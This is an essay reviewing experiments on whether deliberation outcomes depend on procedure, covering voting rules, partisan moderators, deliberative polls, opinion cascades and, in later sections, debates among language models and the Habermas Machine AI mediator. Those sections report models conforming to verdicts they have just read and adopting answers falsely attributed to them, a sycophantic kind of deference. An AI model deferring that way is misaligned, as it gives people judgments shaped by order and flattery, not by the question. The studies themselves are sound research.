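On average, people kept 5.7 points under the median rule and 5.3 under unanimity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of rule probably had little effect because 29 of the 37 groups under the median rule voted unanimously, though the rule didn't require it.

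The groups of selfish people were an exception, keeping 7.6 points under the median rule and 6.8 under unanimity. Jachimowicz reports this difference as significant, but the evidence is weak because the test treats the 48 people as independent when they sat in only 16 groups, and because it is one of several comparisons.

Groups of selfish people became less selfish, although the law of group polarization predicts that they would become more selfish. When they decided alone again, they returned to most of their earlier selfishness. The small remaining change, from 9.0 to 8.6, may just be the usual drift of extreme answers toward the middle. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, suggest that people were following a norm about how to behave in a group. If so, the discussion changed what people were willing to do in front of others but not their own generosity.

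These results don't contradict Karpowitz and colleagues' finding that the effect of the rule depended on the number of women, because neither of these experiments varied that number.

### Moderators who take sides

In the American polls, whether moderators were active or passive made no detectable difference, but none of them argued for a side. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tested what happens when moderators do argue for one.

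In 2007, 107 students in a politics course at Yale voted on their own coursework. One vote was between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long. The other was between a single final exam covering everything and a midterm with a smaller final. The results were binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. Before each vote, they discussed it for 15 minutes in one of 24 small groups, each moderated by a graduate student. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned each moderator a script that was either neutral or in favor of one option. Partisan moderators made three short statements, for example that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of a paper and that one long paper needs fewer ideas. Otherwise they could only nod or shake their heads. Several said afterward that the script had left them feeling paralyzed.

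The moderators still influenced the votes. With neutral moderators, 17 percent of students voted for the long paper. Support was about 20 percentage points higher when moderators argued for it. When they argued for three short papers, support for the long one was 14 points lower. After adjusting for students' initial preferences, that difference was only 7 points, which could be due to chance. In the exam vote, 94 percent of students with neutral moderators chose the midterm. Support for it was about 20 points lower when the moderator argued for the single final. Arguing for the midterm made little difference because nearly everyone already supported it.

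An earlier version, Spada and Vreeland (2010), *Participatory Decision Making*, reports how many individual students changed sides. Of the students who initially wanted three short papers, 30 out of 31 still wanted them after a discussion with a neutral moderator, compared with 20 out of 25 when the moderator argued for the long paper. Across both votes, none of the 58 students whose moderator agreed with them changed sides.

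These are large effects for three scripted remarks, but the published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if students in the same group were independent of one another. The students also had little at stake morally, and people may give way more easily on the length of an essay than on whether to help refugees. But the students knew and cared about their coursework, which should have made them harder to sway.

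In some groups, the experiment also required that everyone have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. This rule favors no option on its face, but it raised support for the unpopular long paper by 17 points, almost as much as a partisan moderator did. It had no clear effect on the exam vote, where the minority was even smaller, so the result may not be reliable.

Outside universities, moderators often have views and power. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, where citizens met in groups to discuss the country's economic priorities. The organizers assigned discussion leaders to groups at random, and some led more than one group. Spada and Vreeland report that differences between leaders explained more than a third of the variation in what groups concluded, and that conclusions tended to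 move toward the leader's preferences.

A third is more impressive if each leader ran many groups. With only two or three each, averages by leader would account for a good part of the variation by luck alone. The match with leaders' preferences is stronger evidence, but the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, by which time the groups might have persuaded the leaders. Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, because leaders would have had to be both very influential and very easily influenced. Unlike at Yale, nobody assigned the preferences at random, so leaders who favored a certain priority may also have differed in confidence or status, and those differences may have swayed their groups instead.

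### Is a partisan moderator part of the procedure?

A defender of deliberation could say that these studies show only what happens when someone breaks the rules. Deliberative polls require neutral moderators, so a moderator who campaigns for the long paper no more discredits deliberation than a bribed juror discredits trial by jury. This seems a fair reply to the Yale experiment, which shows that a moderator can spoil a discussion but not that properly run discussions of the same question reach different conclusions.

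The reply works less well for São Tomé. Leaders there had their own opinions, and nobody had scripted them to campaign. Groups were matched with leaders by chance, which is as arbitrary a feature of the procedure as speaking order. Organizers can train moderators to hide their views, but may struggle to remove every preference. For example, Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators may like consensus and a pleasant atmosphere, and that this could be part of why groups in deliberative polls don't polarize.

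Even at Yale, some of the moderators' influence may have been legitimate. The partisan scripts contained arguments, and some students may have changed their minds because the arguments were good, while others may have followed the person in charge. The experiment can't separate these effects, because every partisan moderator both argued and took a side. Researchers could separate them by giving every group both sets of arguments and varying only whether the moderator endorsed a side. Spada and Vreeland's proposals include warning participants that moderators may influence them and pairing moderators with opposite views.

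Voting rules are harder to deal with than moderators. An organizer can forbid moderators to take sides, but a group that has to decide needs some voting rule, and neither majority rule nor unanimity breaks the norms of deliberation. In the experiments of Karpowitz and colleagues, participation was more equal under unanimity in groups with one woman, and under majority rule in groups with four. Even someone who cared only about equal participation would therefore need to know how many women were in the group before choosing a rule.

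## Whether separate groups given the same question reach the same answer

Two groups with the same voting rule and equally neutral moderators may reach different answers because of who spoke first or which example someone happened to think of. The direct way to test this is to run the same process many times and compare the answers. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with people who influenced one another without discussing anything.

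### Ten parallel populations

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten "worlds" of about 230 people each. People took turns saying online whether they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had chosen statements on which the parties did not yet differ much. In eight of the worlds, each person saw which party had so far been more likely to agree, but not by how much. In the other two, people saw nothing about anyone else's answers.

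Seeing the other answers widened the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement differed by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with about 10 points in the worlds without influence. If these divisions came from the parties' underlying values, the same party should have backed the same statement in every world. But on at least 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character that most Republicans rejected, and in four other worlds the positions were reversed. When Macy and colleagues compared the eight worlds two at a time, the party more likely to agree differed in 49 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

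The first few people to answer strongly influenced the result. The gap between the parties among the first ten people correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The order in which strangers log on to a survey is not a reason for or against robot lawyers, so it is arbitrary in the strict sense.

But nobody in these worlds gave or heard an argument. The experiment also pushed people to think about party by coloring the statements red or blue and asking for their opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Macy and colleagues expect that letting participants talk would have strengthened the influence, because participants would have felt pressure to side with their party. A defender of deliberation would expect the opposite, because people who can weigh arguments need a party label less.

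A second experiment, with 2,310 people, offers limited evidence on this. Before giving an opinion, people had to pick the most plausible explanation of why a party would favor the statement, then predict which party would favor it, with a chance of winning $100. The opinions of the first ten people now predicted the outcome less well (a correlation of 0.42), and opinions in the worlds without influence became the better predictor (0.69). Perhaps thinking even briefly about a statement's content made people depend less on those who came first. But the prize and the prediction task differed too, and the researchers had expected these changes to make influence stronger.

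### When an early lead lasts

Early leads do not always last. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed this experiment and two others to find out whether, and when, a less appealing option can stay ahead because it happened to get ahead early, a result they call lock-in.

Suppose that when two options are equally popular, 45 percent of people choose A and 55 percent choose B. A's disadvantage, $d$, is 0.10. Suppose also that people favor whichever option is ahead, even by one vote, so that A's share jumps by an amount $M$ when it moves from just behind to just ahead. Half of that jump lies above 45 percent, so A's share while it is ahead is

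$$\frac{1-d}{2} + \frac{M}{2}$$

While A leads, more than half of newcomers choose it exactly when $M > d$. If $M$ is 0.20, 55 percent choose A, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that A then has at least a 13 percent chance of staying ahead for good, although most people would have preferred B. If $M$ is 0.06, only 48 percent choose A, and B eventually overtakes it.

Across the three experiments, lock-in occurred on 28 of the 29 questions where the researchers estimated $M$ was larger than $d$, and on 5 of the 26 where it was not. In the experiment on party positions, lock-in occurred on 19 of the 20 statements. In another experiment, on seven questions that were mostly matters of taste, it never occurred, even when the researchers gave the less appealing option a fake lead of about 110 votes to 10.

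One difference is that people in the taste experiment saw the number of votes for each option, while those in the experiment on parties saw only which party was ahead. A lead of one point therefore looked the same as a lead of fifty. Macy and colleagues chose this display partly to keep early leads from disappearing. How often separate populations reach different answers thus depends on a detail of procedure, so the 13 reversals are not a general estimate of how arbitrary political opinions are.

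### Three Texas polls that moved the same way

Repeating real deliberation is expensive, and Morrell, Johnson and Black (2022) observe in *Mini-Public Replication* that scholars of deliberation have used replication too little. The usual example of repeated deliberation is the series of eight deliberative polls on electricity mentioned earlier, which Texas utilities held between 1996 and 1998. About 200 customers took part in each poll, in random groups of 12 to 20.

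Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, use a series of eight deliberative polls to test whether results depend on inessential details such as a persuasive expert, the order of topics or the length of the event. These details varied a good deal between polls. For example, 141 of the 231 experts appeared only once, and none appeared at all eight events. The first three polls asked nearly the same questions, and opinion on a question never shifted significantly one way in one poll and significantly the other way in another.

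That is good evidence that the direction of change was repeatable. Their figures for final opinion look less uniform. Each pair of numbers below gives average support before and after deliberation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Topic | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building fossil fuel plants | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.43, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.50 |
| Importing power | 0.30, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.30, 0.44 |
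| Competition between utilities | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.58, 0.38 |
| Reducing demand through efficiency | 0.63, 0.77 | 0.63, 0.74 | 0.66, 0.81 |
| Using renewable energy | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.66 |

On importing power, all three polls stood at 0.30 before deliberation and were up to 0.18 apart afterwards. Luskin and colleagues group the questions into eleven topics, and on nine of them the gap between the highest and lowest polls was wider after deliberation, though on some by only 0.01 or 0.02. Each poll had more than 200 people, so the largest gaps are hard to attribute to chance differences in who attended.

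The gaps between the polls need not be arbitrary. Importing power may be a better idea in Abilene than in Corpus Christi, and people who knew nothing about it would give the same vague answer in both places until they learned the local facts. The polls would then have diverged because deliberation worked, but the groups would not quite have been answering the same question, so the polls are weaker evidence about whether separate groups given the same question reach the same answer. The first poll also lasted longer than the others, and different experts made different arguments, so nobody can tell which of these differences produced the gaps.

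On deregulation, even the direction of change varied between polls. Opinion moved against competition in the first three polls, where the topic barely came up. In the other five, where participants discussed it directly, support rose in some and fell in others, and most of the changes could have been due to chance.

*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003), an official account of the Texas polls written by consultants and officials, reports that participants' choices between energy sources changed more than their ratings of what was important, such as having enough electricity or meeting everyone's basic needs. In every poll, for instance, more participants named efficiency as their utility's first priority after deliberating than before. This would fit the idea that people bring stable values to a discussion and learn how to serve them. But importance ratings for low cost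 fell in the later polls, in some by a lot. Luskin and colleagues also found significant changes on half of the 18 questions they classed as values and on 42 percent of the 146 they classed as policy attitudes. The two teams sorted the questions differently, and a significant change can be small, but the Texas data don't clearly show that values stayed stable while policy opinions changed.

Comparisons of citizens' juries, which are smaller, give less reason to expect uniform results. Three juries in Scotland considered wind farms, and the jurors in each changed their minds most while receiving information. How much their views changed, and in which direction, depended partly on who was on the jury. With only three juries, it is hard to separate the effect of the members from chance.

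### The order of topics in New Haven

The New Haven poll is a cleaner test because the organizers randomly assigned its sixteen groups to discuss either the airport or the sharing of tax revenue first. Comparing the midpoint and final surveys can show whether the two orders led to the same views.

The figures below come from *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. They measure movement toward towns sharing revenue voluntarily, rather than each keeping its own, on a scale from −1 to 1.

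| Order | Change by the midpoint | Change after the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing first | +0.31 | +0.09 |
| Airport first | −0.01 | +0.32 |

By the end, people who began with revenue sharing had moved by about 0.40 and the others by about 0.31. The difference between the two orders shrank from 0.33 at the midpoint to 0.10. The researchers do not report testing that final difference, but with only 132 people compared, it could easily be due to chance.

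On the airport, people in both orders moved toward ending passenger service, by 0.17 if they discussed the airport first and 0.09 if they didn't. Neither figure changed much afterward, and the difference between them could also be chance. The researchers suggest that opinion had less room to move because people had already heard the arguments. According to J-PAL, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

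The order of topics made no clear difference to people's final views. This is modest evidence against procedure-sensitivity, and the change in procedure was mild. On Sunday morning everyone discussed both topics again, which may have erased any effect of the order. The topics were also only loosely connected, and the groups made no binding decisions, so the result doesn't conflict with List's theorem about decisions that constrain later ones.

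The participants also ranked the options, so the researchers could measure a kind of agreement that does not require people to want the same thing. People might all place the four revenue-sharing options on one line, from full local control to compulsory sharing, and like an option less the further it is from their favorite. Their favorites can then differ, but majority votes between pairs of options cannot form a cycle in which each option loses to another. The largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line rose from 52 to 80 percent on revenue sharing, and from 77 to 81 percent on the airport. On revenue sharing it rose under both orders of discussion, mostly in the session where people discussed that topic. When more rankings fit one line, the result depends less on the order in which the group votes on the options, even if its members are no closer to agreeing on an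 answer.

### Who agrees with whom

The largest body of data on repeated small-group discussion comes from Meta's Community Forums, two online deliberative polls. The 2022 poll had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and more than 2,000 small-group discussions. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries. Goyal and colleagues studied whether participants in both polls kept their positions relative to one another, which averages and measures of spread cannot show.

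Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$. It takes every pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher answer before deliberation also gave the higher answer afterward:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Take four people, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, who start at 2, 4, 6 and 8. They form six pairs. If all four move halfway toward the average of 5, they finish at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Every pair keeps its order, so $\tau$ is 1, although the spread has halved. If instead Ann and Ben swap their starting answers, and so do Cara and Dan, the average and the spread stay the same. But two pairs have reversed and four have not, so $\tau$ is $(4-2)/6$, or about 0.33.

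Answers get reshuffled somewhat whenever people take a survey twice, so comparing with the control groups is essential. In 2022, $\tau$ was lower among people who deliberated than among controls on 69 of 71 questions (97 percent), and in 2023 on 41 of 44 (93 percent). Typical values were 0.25 for people who deliberated and 0.30 for controls in 2022, and 0.33 and 0.39 in 2023.

The effect is very consistent but small. The share of pairs that keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so in 2022 about 62% of pairs kept their order among people who deliberated, compared with 65% among those who only answered the survey twice. This means about 35% of pairs changed order without deliberation, which is most of the 38% that changed with it.

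The spread of opinion changed less consistently. It shrank on nearly every question among the controls, but among participants it grew on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 4 of the 44 in 2023. In both events, deliberation brought people together on some questions and pushed them apart on others.

Goyal and colleagues take the reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views and did not just drift toward the average. That may be right, but conformity can also reshuffle people if they conform to different groups. Suppose Ann (2) and Cara (6) are in one room, Ben (4) and Dan (8) are in another, and everyone moves three-quarters of the way to their room's average. Ann and Cara finish at 3.5 and 4.5, and Ben and Dan at 5.5 and 6.5. Ben has overtaken Cara, and $\tau$ has fallen to 0.67, although nobody considered an argument. Conformity of this kind would not explain why the spread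 grew on 28 questions, so it can't be the only cause. Calculating $\tau$ within each room and comparing the rooms' averages would each help to distinguish conformity from reconsideration. The published figures pool everyone, so they don't show whether the rooms reached the same answer.

### Why an average can repeat when groups do not

Deliberative polls report averages over many groups, and such averages can be stable even if the groups themselves go in all directions. If the end points of similar groups have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $G$ independent groups has a standard deviation of

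$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{G}}$$

If groups' final support for some policy averages 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, about one group in six will finish below 3.5 and another one in six above 6.5. But the average of sixteen groups has a standard deviation of less than 0.4, so the averages of two polls of sixteen groups each would usually be within about half a point of each other. The organizers could fairly report that the result had replicated, even if one group finished at 3 and another at 7.

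Real groups vary in this way to some extent. In the 21 polls, Luskin and colleagues found that groups' inward and outward movements nearly canceled out. The party experiment is a more dramatic case. If Democrats backed a statement in four worlds and Republicans backed it in the other four, the average gap between the parties across all eight could be close to zero. Another eight worlds might well produce nearly the same average, even though no single world would have a gap that small.

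A stable average shows that a poll's overall result doesn't depend on which participants were grouped together. But if the procedure shifts every group half a point toward one side, the average shifts with them, and adding more groups would only measure that shifted average more precisely.

*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) describes a 2009 deliberative poll in which 348 people from across the European Union spent three days in a hotel outside Brussels, at the EU's expense, discussing immigration and climate change in groups of about 25. Compared with a control group, they became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate. They also became more favorable to the EU, which was not one of the two topics. Sanders tested five explanations, including learning, the quality of the discussion and conformity within the small groups, and found none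 satisfactory. Perhaps people came to like the EU because they had spent a pleasant weekend with other Europeans as its guests. Every group had that experience, so comparing the groups could not reveal its effect, and a second weekend in the same hotel would probably have the same result.

For many purposes, the spread between groups matters as much as the average. A court uses one jury, and a government usually convenes one citizens' assembly. If similar assemblies would have finished anywhere from 3 to 7 on a scale, with an average of 5, the people affected by the one that met could get a recommendation far from that average. An organizer could estimate the spread by splitting the assembly into several groups that deliberate separately, and publishing the position each group reached before conferring with the others.

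## Language models that deliberate under different protocols

A researcher can give the same language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same question under different protocols, so that only the procedure changes. People would remember the earlier discussion, but the models carry nothing over from it unless the researcher includes it in the text they receive.

Chance still affects the results, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but a researcher can average it out by running thousands of discussions. The larger limitation is that the results may not carry over to people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models agreed more than the people whose discussions they were replaying, and that the rules for ending a discussion did not explain the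 difference. Experiments with models can therefore show that a protocol can change an outcome when everything else is fixed, but not how large the effect would be among people.

### Tests on models from 2026

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, changed only the speaking order. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, which took turns for four rounds and then decided by majority. The groups answered 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. The researchers measured influence using only the questions where the two kinds of model disagreed when asked alone and the group chose one of their two answers. On these questions, the group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last.

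These questions have right answers, so the speaking orders can be compared by accuracy. Groups were right 68.8 percent of the time when the stronger model went first and 66.4 percent when it went last. Part of the effect may come from being outnumbered, since a model that speaks last responds to two others that may already agree.

On questions of opinion, recent models seem less likely to change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The models used extended reasoning, working through a problem at length before answering. Each model first answered independently, then replied to the others under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71 to 96 percent of replies under friendly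 instructions, and in 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones. But they kept their original answer in 92 to 97 percent of cases, whatever the tone.

Many of these models agreed from the start, so they had little reason to change their answers. Qian therefore also ran debates in which one model had secret instructions to oppose the other. The model without those instructions changed its answer 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent in the ordinary debates.

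Having already given an answer may be part of the reason. One model, Qwen3.8, gave the option it had chosen a probability of 46 percent when it saw only the question, and 93 percent when the text also included its own answer. This resembles the behavior of the Geneva students who stated a position at the start and then changed little, though a model that rereads its own answer also rereads its reasons.

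Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and falsely told them that they had previously chosen an answer they had not favored. GPT-4o, from 2024, then preferred that answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent when the researchers attributed it to "some people". The newer GPT-5.4 preferred it only 12 percent of the time. When models adopted the attributed answer, seven of the eight kept it in 26 to 47 percent of cases even after reading an argument for their original view, and the eighth kept it in 86 percent. This is a simple form of path dependence, because the final answer depended on what the model was told it had chosen earlier.

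Another of their experiments varied the group's composition instead, by changing how many of a model's three companions opposed it. On average, the five more capable models became more confident in their original answer even when two companions argued against it. When all three argued against it, these five models gave way in 41.5 percent of trials, compared with 91.5 percent for the two less capable models.

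Longer debates produce more agreement. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares groups of models that debated with groups in which each model only reflected on its own answer. By the twelfth round, 94 to 99 percent of initially divided groups were unanimous after debating, compared with about 36 percent after reflecting. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous through debate, 73 to 83 percent settled on the initial majority's answer. Debate therefore mostly spread the majority's answer, including when it was wrong. Qian's debates lasted only four or five turns, which may be one reason they show much less movement.

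The way a debate ends matters too. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three models represented different parties to an ethical dilemma. After three rounds of plain debate, only 6 percent of groups agreed completely. When the researchers combined the changes each model had asked for into one proposal and had the models vote to accept or reject it, 78 of 82 groups accepted it unanimously. The two figures measure different things, though, because the first counts groups whose models picked the same option from a fixed list, and the second counts groups whose models accepted a compromise that included almost everything they had requested.

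### Who is to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes

The most direct test of protocol on moral questions, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), used slightly older models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which commenters disagreed most. The possible verdicts were that the poster was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or there was too little information.

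GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these dilemmas, usually in pairs. In the parallel protocol, each model gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the sequential protocol, the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. The models were instructed to put the correct verdict above agreement. Including later runs with other models, the study covers more than 30,000 debates.

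The table shows how often each model changed its first verdict in parallel debate, as a share of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Revisions | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% | 17.4% |

These shares understate the contrast, because a debate ended as soon as the models agreed. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on 66.1 percent of dilemmas, so they could revise their verdicts only on the other 33.9 percent. Claude revised its verdict on about 83 percent of those, and GPT-4.1 on about 9 percent.

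GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in the sequential protocol. When Claude went first, nearly 90 percent of their debates ended in the first round because GPT-4.1 gave the verdict it had just read. When GPT-4.1 went first, only 40 percent ended that early. The average of the two orders is about 65 percent, almost the same as in parallel debate. As in the made-up example of harsh and lenient groups, a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the effect of speaking order.

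The protocol therefore affected whose moral judgment prevailed. In their first verdicts in parallel debate, Claude put at least some blame on the poster in about 33 percent of dilemmas and GPT-4.1 in about 13 percent. The final verdicts after parallel debate mostly resembled GPT-4.1's. In sequential debate with Claude first, nearly 90 percent of the final verdicts matched Claude's opening ones. The same two models probably judged the same posters considerably more harshly in that sequential debate than in parallel debate.

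When all three models took turns, they almost always reached agreement, but their verdict still depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group cleared the poster and blamed the other party in more than 70 percent of dilemmas. The group no longer favored this verdict when Claude spoke second.

### Inertia and conformity

To separate the forces at work, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model with two main ingredients. Inertia is a language model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to repeat verdicts that others have given. Each possible verdict $v$ gets a score:

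$$s_v = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m I_v + \gamma^{\text{prev}}_m\, n^{\text{prev}}_v + \gamma^{\text{within}}_m\, n^{\text{within}}_v$$

Here $\theta_{mv}$ is how much language model $m$ favors that verdict in general, and $\phi_{dv}$ is how well the verdict suits dilemma $d$. $I_v$ is 1 if the model gave that verdict in the last round and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha_m$ measures inertia. The two counts, $n^{\text{prev}}_v$ and $n^{\text{within}}_v$, are the number of times the verdict has come up in previous rounds and earlier in the current round, and the $\gamma$ coefficients measure conformity to each. The probability of a verdict is then

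$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible verdicts. Adding a coefficient to a verdict's score multiplies its odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio for repeating | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own last verdict | 8.31 | 2.76 | 4.39 |
| A verdict from a previous round | 1.30 | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| A verdict from earlier in the same round | 9.20 | 5.21 | 1.03 |

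Suppose that only two verdicts are plausible and that they are otherwise equally likely. If another model has just given one of them in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 repeats it are 9.20 to 1, so the probability is

$$\frac{9.20}{9.20 + 1} \approx 0.90$$

The same calculation gives 84 percent for Gemini and 51 percent for Claude, which is barely more than a coin toss.

The estimates also explain how GPT-4.1 could be the hardest model to move in parallel debate and the easiest in sequential debate. In parallel debate, it has already given a verdict when it reads a different one. Its own verdict has odds of 8.31 and the other model's has odds of 1.30, so the chance that it switches in the next round is 1.30/(1.30 + 8.31), or about 14 percent. In sequential debate with Claude first, GPT-4.1 reads Claude's verdict before giving its own, and the chance that it gives the same verdict is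 90 percent.

This account fits Claude less well. If Claude ignored what GPT-4.1 had just said, the two models should have agreed in the first round about 66 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 went first, as they did when answering in parallel, but they agreed only 40 percent of the time. Perhaps Claude tended to move away from verdicts it had just read from GPT-4.1, or perhaps GPT-4.1 gave different verdicts when told that it would go first. Each model's conformity figure is averaged over all its debates, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding more terms to the statistical model also shrank many of the coefficients, though the differences between models mostly remained.

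Not all models conform. In the later runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a same-round odds ratio of about 0.5, so in the two-verdict example it would repeat the verdict it had just read only a third of the time. Instructions also affected how often models agreed. In parallel debate between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the share of debates that ended without agreement fell from 17.4 to 7.3 percent when Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to treat agreement as equally important as being correct, and rose from 17.4 to 23.9 percent when they told the models to concentrate on convincing each other.

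### Whether the values converged too

Two models could agree on a verdict for different reasons, so the researchers had another language model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication and empathy. They measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values in both by the number in either. If two explanations cite five values each and share three, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

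The table covers parallel debates that began with disagreement.

| Pair | Reached agreement: first round, last round | Did not: first round, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.30 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.27, 0.43 | 0.27, 0.31 |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 0.27, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.27 |

When the models came to agree on a verdict, the values they cited became more alike. After changing a verdict, Claude and Gemini often adopted values that GPT-4.1 had emphasized, such as personal autonomy. GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy and understanding.

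The models may have agreed on a verdict first and come to share values afterward. A model that switches to clearing the poster has to justify its new verdict, and it is likely to cite the values the other model has just used. The automatic labels are also rough. When one of the researchers labeled 100 explanations by hand, the average similarity to the automatic labels was only 0.53.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once. With 1,000 dilemmas, chance can't explain a gap between 90 and 40 percent, but the verdict on any one dilemma might change in a second run. When each model judged alone, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as in the first round of parallel debate about 86 percent of the time, Claude about 75 percent and Gemini only 54 percent. Noise alone doesn't explain Gemini's difference, because it blamed only the other party in about 27 percent of dilemmas when it judged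 alone and in about 51 percent when its instructions described a debate, before it had read anything from its opponent.

Newer models have replaced all three, none of which used extended reasoning. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of parallel and sequential moral verdicts with models from 2026. Qian's results suggest that such models, like GPT-4.1, would rarely revise their verdicts in parallel deliberation. But Qian's models always answered independently first, so the results don't show what those models would do if they heard another view before giving their own.

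### AI as a mediator between people

AI can also affect human deliberation by mediating it. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants.

Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning draft. The participants write criticisms of it, and the system drafts and selects a revised statement in the same way. The participants never talk to one another directly.

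According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided at the end. Simply sharing opinions did not have this effect, according to the 2024 article's summary, so the mediation seems to have changed people's final views. The reason is less clear. On some topics, different groups moved in the same direction, which could be because one side had better arguments or because the machine's statements favored that side. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that the original study looked for a link between bias in the statements and changes in people's opinions and found none.

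The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. The result of an election depends on the rule for counting votes. Suppose the system has three drafts and predicts how much each of three people would like them, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Draft | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
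| Z | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.3 |

Ann and Ben both like draft X best, so it would beat either of the others in a majority vote. The Habermas Machine's method, a form of ranked voting, would therefore choose X. A rule that maximizes average approval would choose Z, and a Rawlsian rule, which maximizes the approval of the least satisfied person, would choose Y. Three groups with identical opinions could receive different statements of their common ground if each used a different rule.

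An earlier version of the system used rules ranging from the average to the Rawlsian one. Tessler and colleagues say designers could openly adjust the rule to give minorities more weight. The number of rounds also affects how much weight different views get. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight.

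These choices clearly affect the statement, but whether they affect what people think afterward is less clear. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned groups to different counting rules and then compared their members' private opinions. An earlier trial gives some reason to doubt a large effect. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), one person in each online political conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, but neither person's policy positions changed. However, that assistant didn't propose a shared position, which is what the Habermas Machine is designed to do.

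In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so people don't have to keep reading and replying. This makes the results on debates between models directly relevant. If representatives answer one after another, a person's influence might depend on her representative's place in the order.

### Asking the public to set rules for AI

Some AI companies have asked the public what rules their models should follow. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. That year, OpenAI funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews these projects.

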